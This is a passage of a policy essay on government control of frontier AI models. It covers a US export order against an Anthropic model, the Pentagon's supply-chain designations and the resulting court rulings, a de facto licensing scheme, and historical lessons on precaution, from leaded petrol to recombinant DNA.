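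Anthropic described a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about those flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, quotes a researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

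Both sides agreed that the bypass existed but disagreed about how much it added to what an attacker could already do. Testers can measure this. Suppose hackers could break into 12 company networks out of 100 using the bypassed Fable, and 11 of the same 12 using GPT-5.5. Withdrawing Fable would then protect one network. If GPT-5.5 would get them into only two of the 12, withdrawing Fable would protect ten. An official needs results for both models to know which case applies, so a demonstration on Fable alone isn't enough.

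Amazon's report was not public, and the government disclosed no specific threat. The Commerce Department had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release, but outsiders could not tell whether the department's testers had confirmed what Amazon found. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* complains that a few people were making policy in private based on reports nobody else could read. This secrecy left the public to decide which interested party to believe, though it doesn't show that the order was wrong.

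### Two rulings on the same supplier

The Pentagon had made its own declaration about Anthropic in March. It concerned danger to military systems rather than to the public, but unlike the export order it produced evidence that judges could examine.

The dispute began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use another law to compel it to supply Claude on the ground that the model was essential to national security. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two similarly worded statutes.

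The company challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California: 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Washington: 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
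|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | similar acts, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Hostile motive | needed | not needed |
| Notice before the decision | the Constitution required it | a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Punishment for public criticism | yes | no, a contract dispute |
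| Result | designation struck down | designation upheld |

The Pentagon's only explanation in the California record was a four-page memorandum, dated after President Trump and Hegseth had announced the decision on social media. The official who wrote it feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. But the same official had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "we are very close here" in an email about the contract on 4 March, the day the company learned of the formal designation.

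The judge concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote. Her account of the memorandum also shows a practical reason to hear from a company before acting against it, since Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote control in one meeting.

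In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic's open practice of training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulating the product, so he did not need to decide whether the company might sabotage anything. The test, he wrote, was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. He also thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic entirely instead of reviewing every system that used Claude.

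The difference between "subvert" and "manipulate" therefore determined how much the government had to prove. The California statute required some basis for suspecting a hostile act, and the government had almost none, but under the other statute it could rely on a restriction that Anthropic admitted. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, objected that this reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives a more ordinary example, a software supplier that can cut off customers who don't pay.

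The California court permanently barred the government from enforcing the first designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, but the second remains in force. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

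### A licensing system without a licensing law

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The executive order expressly did not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but critics say the government created one anyway.

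The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* bases its case on events from June to August. On 12 June the government showed that it could pull a model from the market. On 26 June OpenAI began the limited preview of GPT-5.6 that the government had asked for, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a general release. In early August officials reportedly finished the rules for the voluntary scheme and declined to publish them.

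*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what was still unknown in October, including who may read the rules, which models they cover, and whether a developer that takes part can also share its models with other governments. Conner warns that secret approval could become a political weapon. A president could give his own party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other side, or delay a company that competes with one his family has invested in. Conner presents these as possibilities and gives no evidence that either has happened.

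The administration argues that participation is voluntary. The executive order states this, OpenAI agreed to a request, and officials describe the Fable order as an emergency measure against a company that would not cooperate. Conner himself accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Conner's description of the system is still mostly right. A legal licensing system includes a duty to apply, published criteria, a decision, and a penalty for going ahead without a licence. By July 2026, AI companies faced something like the decision and had good reason to fear the penalty, but they had no duty to apply and no published criteria. In one respect this is worse for them than a formal system, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*,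 likewise argues that the executive order relies on broad discretion and avoids both ordinary rulemaking and accountability to judges. The weakness of Conner's case is that its evidence comes from two companies over a few weeks. Both models eventually went on general sale, and companies may not keep asking permission after this administration ends.

### How judges review a declaration of danger

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the US Supreme Court said that courts must generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". Environmental campaigners had challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, when it licensed reactors, that permanently buried waste would release no radioactivity. Nobody could know this, since no permanent store existed. The Court upheld the assumption unanimously.

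That principle would help an agency that restricted AI as much as it helped one that permitted reactors. But the Commission had held public proceedings, admitted the uncertainty and deliberately overestimated some other releases to allow for it. The judges could read the reasoning they deferred to, while a court reviewing the Fable order would have had a letter that gave almost no reasons.

Judges now defer much less to agencies on what a statute means. For 40 years they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide what the law means for themselves. Whether remote use is an "export" is a question about the law's meaning. *Loper Bright* did not change how judges treat an agency's factual judgements, such as how dangerous the bypass was. A statute can also give an agency discretion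 on purpose, and § 4817 requires the Commerce Secretary to set "appropriate" controls.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. A power to switch off models that hundreds of millions of people use is probably important enough. But Legion could not have counted on the doctrine. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. In February 2026 the court held that an emergency-powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

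Legion also faced a more basic obstacle, because the export-control statute exempts most decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which American courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger has to show that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. The government lost the Benzene case because it had not made a finding that the statute required, but a company challenging an export order may never get to argue about findings.

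Secrecy makes review even harder, but courts have ways to deal with it. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the government had forced a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Judges can read classified material in private. They also let officials act first and explain later when the matter is urgent, for example when a warning would lead a terrorist group to move its money. The California judge found no such urgency in Anthropic's case. She also noted that the government had filed its entire record publicly, so the need for secrecy could not explain why it had told the company nothing.

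The government could make a stronger case that the Fable order was urgent, because instructions for getting around a safeguard can spread online in minutes. Anthropic also had some informal notice, if officials really did spend hours pleading with it, but customers such as Legion had none.

### What each side would accept

The case for letting officials decide is partly that they can act faster than Congress, which can't pass a law over a weekend. A government may also know from secret intelligence that a hostile state is already trying to exploit a particular weakness. British proposals and EU law include powers to intervene that rest on similar reasoning. But the need for speed justifies relying on officials' judgment only for the first few days. By the second week of the Fable order, officials had had enough time to test the bypass on other models and publish a summary of the results.

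Expertise is a less certain advantage. The Commerce Department has people who test AI models, but the officials who administer export controls mostly deal with goods, software and destinations. An official with broad power to declare a danger may not have consulted the right engineers. The Pentagon, for example, misunderstood how its own supplier's product worked.

R Street objects that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, even though the same bypass reportedly worked on it. If two products pose the same danger and officials restrict only one, they should be able to explain why. This is a useful test of arbitrariness because outsiders can apply it without seeing secret information. But two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, which makes it harder to argue that they simply wanted to punish Anthropic. They may have been learning as they went.

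Anthropic does not object to government control as such. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing two days before the letter arrived. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The bill Anthropic supports would also require the Commerce Department to present its evidence to a federal judge.

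Other critics would accept some secrecy. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export rules have long published the strength of encryption that triggers a control while keeping the government's methods of assessment classified. Officials could similarly publish the level of hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the test itself secret. Keeping it secret would also make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the law required disclosure and allowed a court to review the decision, and perhaps Congress to override it.

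Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that any licensing system for weights should include protections for free speech, although it is unclear whether weights count as speech. One American model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. The Supreme Court required a board that wanted to ban a film to go to court quickly and prove its case there, so that delay alone could not keep the film banned.

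The administration has said less about what limits it would accept. It rejected mandatory licensing in its executive order, has kept the rules of its voluntary scheme secret, and argued in the supply-chain cases that a company could respond after the decision. It would probably accept a deadline more readily than published criteria, since a deadline would still let it act first.

A workable compromise might therefore start with an order that lapses after a week unless a judge, who could read the classified evidence, finds reasonable grounds to extend it for another week. A named official would have to sign a finding that the model adds a serious danger beyond what rival products already allow, and give the company the unclassified evidence within a day or two. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to defend the Fable order twice before lifting it, with the first hearing on 19 June, four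 days before Legion sued.

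## Which error costs more, and does the law correct it?

Governments that poorly understand a technology can raise a false alarm and restrict something that proves harmless, or miss a danger and leave people exposed to something that proves harmful. How long each mistake lasts matters as much as which does more damage, the question people usually argue about. If the Fable order was a mistake, it was a short one, because the Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days.

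Restricting a product is the better bet when

$$p\,M\,t_M > (1-p)\,F\,t_F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the product is dangerous, $M$ is the damage it does each year if it is, and $F$ is the yearly loss from restricting it if it is harmless. The missed danger lasts $t_M$ years and the false alarm lasts $t_F$ years.

A dangerous food additive might do £40 million of damage a year, while a needless ban might cost £10 million a year. If officials would correct either mistake after five years, they should ban the additive when the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. That threshold rises to 50 per cent if a needless ban would last 20 years, and falls to about 6 per cent if instead a dangerous additive would stay on sale for 20 years. A government can therefore act on weaker evidence if it can easily lift the restriction later.

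The formula suits harms that build up year by year. If a disaster would happen all at once, $M t_M$ becomes a single loss, and correcting the law afterwards does not reduce it.

### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to restrict harmless things. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner checked the examples these critics give. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of books and articles.

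They counted a case as a real false alarm only if it met two conditions, which come from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. A regulator must have acted to reduce the suspected risk, and later evidence must give at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. The entries in their list add up as follows:

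| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator acted | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

Two of the four false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and do as much damage as the year before. In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The other two led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin and the slow approval of food irradiation.

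Four false alarms in 88 cases is less than 5 per cent, but the figure depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Showing that something is harmless is much harder than showing that it is harmful. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". A needless restriction can therefore remain among the unsettled cases for decades while it continues to burden people. Of the 32 cases classed as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. If every unsettled case turned out to be a needless restriction, the total would rise to 36 of the 88.

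Some of the classifications are also open to dispute. For example, the list includes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regards it as generally safe.

A bigger problem is that the sample consists of complaints. Writers who dislike regulation tend to repeat famous examples whether or not they are good, so the sample may contain too many weak cases. It also leaves out false alarms that nobody noticed, such as a useful product that a company abandoned because it expected a ban. Hansen and Tickner show that most of the critics' favourite examples are wrong, but they go too far in concluding that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Only five of the 34 case studies collected by the European Environment Agency describe precautionary action, because its editors were mainly looking for missed warnings.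 Because both collections were hand-picked, they cannot show which mistake is more common.

Better evidence comes from before the first collection appeared in 2001, when its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. Industry had a strong incentive to supply such examples, but the editors received none they thought suitable.

Hansen and Tickner also say that false alarms cost mainly money, with swine flu as the exception. In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a flu virus that resembled the one behind the pandemic of 1918–19, and one of them died. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme that December. By then they had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, including six deaths, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. No epidemic followed. One adviser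 had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but others thought distributing it would then take too long.

False alarms about nuclear power may have caused deaths by keeping coal power stations open. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites an estimate that pollution from American coal power stations caused 13,200 deaths in 2010, more than three times the roughly 4,000 cancer deaths projected from the Chernobyl accident. Hansen and Tickner answer that American utilities stopped ordering reactors mostly because of the expense.

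### Two mistakes that lasted

Officials noticed the swine flu mistake quickly because vaccinated people fell ill and the epidemic did not arrive. A false alarm can last much longer when the people it harms don't know that it harmed them.

Exposing food to radiation kills bacteria and insects. The FDA approved irradiation for canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. That was a reasonable response to the evidence. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the research and concluded that food irradiated at doses up to 10 kilograys was safe. The FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and later fruit, poultry and red meat, but many shoppers avoided food with the required label.

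The European Union has been slower to allow food irradiation. Its common list of permitted foods, adopted in 1999, covers only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, although some member countries allow more. The EU's own scientific committee had found irradiated food safe. Irradiating a tenth of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year, by one American estimate. Hansen and Tickner think the loss to consumers was small because better hygiene can also prevent food poisoning, but the people who still got food poisoning could not have known that irradiation would have protected them.

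Leaded petrol was a missed danger, and that mistake did much more harm. In October 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive. The manufacturer suspended sales in 1925 while a federal committee investigated. In January 1926, after examining about 250 drivers and garage workers, the committee decided it had no good grounds for a ban, but it recommended further research as more people used the fuel. The government did not pay for that research, and industry financed most of the work on the subject for about 40 years. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre, largely because refiners were taking lead out of petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

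The 1925 pause in sales of leaded gasoline came at the right time, when few cars used the fuel. It failed because a study lasting a few months could not detect a slow poison, and because sales resumed with no requirement that anyone finish the research. Long delays are common in the European Environment Agency's case studies, where it often took decades, and sometimes over a century, to act on a problem after it was identified.

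### How biologists restricted themselves and then relaxed

Molecular biologists handled a pause better in the 1970s. They had learned to join genes from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, usually inside the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Some of them worried that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease. *Trust in Science* recounts that in 1974 a group of leading researchers published a letter asking colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

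The pause was short. Scientists met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*) and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the suspected danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, so that anything that escaped would probably die.

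Some people living near the laboratories wanted more. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University, voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*). The council later extended it by three months while a citizens' board studied the matter (The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*). In February 1977 the council unanimously passed its *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, which banned the most dangerous class of experiment and allowed fines of $200 a day.

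The ordinance required laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines "or any amendment thereof", so most of the local law would change whenever the national guidelines did. Stricter national rules therefore applied automatically. But if the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment below that of June 1976, a city committee had to approve the experiment.

The NIH soon began to loosen its rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the struggle over the first major revision ended in December 1978. That month the NIH also added 14 people to its advisory committee, including six who were not biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment requirements for some experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research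 Service (1982).

The NIH was able to relax the rules because it could change its guidelines without an Act of Congress, it paid for experiments on the risks, and the scientists who had asked for the restrictions later wanted them lifted. The fears proved exaggerated. The precautions probably do not explain the lack of epidemics, because none followed after the rules were relaxed and the experiments became far more common.

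The restrictions still hindered some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. The company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, and was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

Cambridge was slower than Washington to relax its rules. In 1977 the city required laboratories to be "effectively free" of rodents and insects. When it extended the rules in 1981, it changed this to "totally and completely free", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The city still became a centre of biotechnology, and Cambridge Day credits the debate over the ordinance for the boom. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would probably have attracted the companies anyway, but the rules clearly didn't drive them away.

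### Acting while action is still possible

The British scholar David Collingridge explained why many missed dangers last so long. When a technology is new, a government can change it fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies have built factories, workers depend on the jobs and customers have changed their habits, so the technology is hard to change. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. He concluded that people should prefer technologies and policies that are easy to change later.

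*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience since the 1970s has been less bleak than the dilemma suggests. Governments have controlled many new technologies that posed familiar kinds of risk, such as emitting a known pollutant. Airlines and nuclear operators have built safety checks into equipment and training. Risks from scientific research have also been easier to manage than risks from products already on sale, which helps explain the success with recombinant DNA. The article finds that governments have more trouble with newly discovered causes of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with broad, poorly defined abilities. Advanced AI presents all three problems.

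Wansley, in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, proposed a way round the dilemma in 2016. American agencies must answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and defend each rule in court, so they wait until they have enough information. Meanwhile the industry hires lobbyists and forms a trade association, and the public gets used to the product. Wansley calls this entrenchment. He would have Congress pass a law that let agencies act in stages:

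1. The agency shows that a significant risk is plausible, meaning that it is consistent with existing scientific evidence. It would not need a study showing harm.
2. It runs randomised experiments with the technology and with possible safety measures.
3. If necessary, it temporarily bans or limits the technology outside the experiments.
4. It either writes a permanent rule by the normal procedure or lifts the restriction.

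Courts could review whether the risk was plausible and whether the restriction was too broad or lasted too long, but not how the agency designed its experiments. The plausibility test would exclude the fear that fluoride in drinking water causes disease, because extensive research contradicts it. The test would have allowed early action on electronic cigarettes.

Wansley admits that he can support the theory only with examples, and one of the main ones is ambiguous. Fracking uses pressurised liquid to release oil and gas from rock. In 2011 a draft report by the Environmental Protection Agency linked it to polluted groundwater in Pavillion, Wyoming. After heavy criticism, the agency handed the investigation to the state, and the drilling company provided some of the funding. According to the final report in 2015, fracking fluid was unlikely to have reached the shallower depths from which people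 drew water. By then the industry was large, and one estimate it had funded attributed 2.1 million jobs in 2012 to this kind of oil and gas extraction. The case shows how quickly an industry can gain influence, but it does not prove that regulators missed a danger.

Wansley's temporary ban might also last longer than he intends. The agency could keep it in place while writing the permanent rule, and the EPA took ten years to write its first asbestos ban. Established companies might support a temporary ban to keep out competitors, but Wansley thinks they would often prefer to enter the new market themselves, as tobacco companies did when they bought makers of electronic cigarettes.

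For AI, Wansley's method would work best on ordinary harms. An agency could randomly choose which hospitals use an AI system, then compare the number of mistakes at hospitals with and without it. It could not run such a trial on the risk of losing control of an AI system, and Wansley says that randomised experiments may be impossible or unethical for catastrophic risks. The best time to restrict general-purpose chatbots has passed, since hundreds of millions of people use them. A moratorium would be politically easier for a kind of system that nobody has released yet.

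### Building the correction into the law

A legislature that expects to make mistakes can plan for them. The simplest way is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This forces a decision, but not necessarily one that has much to do with the evidence. A 2015 American law protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over spending, and Congress revived it that November.

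Legislators can also renew a measure out of habit. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress temporarily suspended the ban and required a warning label instead, then repeatedly extended the suspension. The label stayed until 2000, by which time most scientists had concluded that saccharin did not affect people the same way. Sunset clauses seem more useful for an emergency order about one product than for a whole system of regulation, since companies may put off complying with a law they expect to expire.

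A review duty requires an official to reconsider the law at set times. California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53 has produced no results yet, because the first recommendations are not due until January. It has already been too slow in one respect, since the public learned from Anthropic rather than the state that advanced models were falling below the compute threshold.

If the legislature accepted the Department of Technology's advice in 2027, the amendment would normally take effect in January 2028. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds in that year, a threshold that was right when recommended would be three times too high when it became law.

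Delegated legislation is faster. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, and the South Korean government can change its threshold by decree. The NIH guidelines show that this can work well when the agency keeps gathering evidence. But the same speed lets officials loosen a rule under pressure from industry. The NIH discussed proposed changes at public meetings before its director decided, which made it harder to loosen the rules quietly.

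Officials can learn from incident reports what to change, and civil aviation has the best record of doing so. Airlines and regulators study minor failures as well as crashes, and fatal accidents have declined for decades. But incident reports mostly help officials correct for dangers they missed. A banned product causes no accidents, whether or not it was dangerous, so officials cannot learn from the reports that the ban was a mistake. To find out, they need controlled trials or evidence from countries that allowed the product. The swine flu programme was a partial exception, because doctors reported that the precaution itself was hurting people.

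The EU corrected its AI law in 2026 by ordinary legislation. Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for some of them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards to comply, but the EU had published none as of the first quarter of 2026, according to Asym Intel. The core duties for general-purpose models did not change.

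The Commission had proposed the delay only six months earlier, which is quick for an EU law. The EU was correcting an unrealistic timetable, not responding to evidence that high-risk AI was safer than legislators had thought. People affected by these systems will wait at least another year for protection. If the standards are late again, the same argument will support another delay.

### What caution has cost in AI

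The figures on delayed AI models that Smith used against the British clause come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

About 41 releases (11 per cent) reached the EU later than the United States or never, and about 26 (7 per cent) were late or missing in the UK. The study lists 68 cases, apparently counting a model twice if it was late in both places. The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each, and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten of the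 months they studied and were not yet enforceable.

The percentages count a minor model the same as the best one available, and a short delay the same as a refusal to release. Users in the UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. Users in the EU had to wait once, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, although software developers could use the model immediately. Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases in the EU, at about 26 per cent, so the overall figure partly reflects one company's choices. A company may also prefer to blame a regulator when its product isn't ready.

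The data begin one month after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, so the researchers could not compare releases before and after it. They also did not estimate what users lost by waiting or what the privacy rules achieved. Some of the delays may have been false alarms, and others may have protected people's data as legislators intended.

One of the researchers, John Lidiard, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should consider the risk of such delays. The EU was by then considering changes to make its data rules more workable for AI developers. Delays had also become less common, perhaps because regulators had explained how the existing rules applied. Among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, GovAI found none that reached Europe late. It suggested that American national security concerns might now be the greater barrier.
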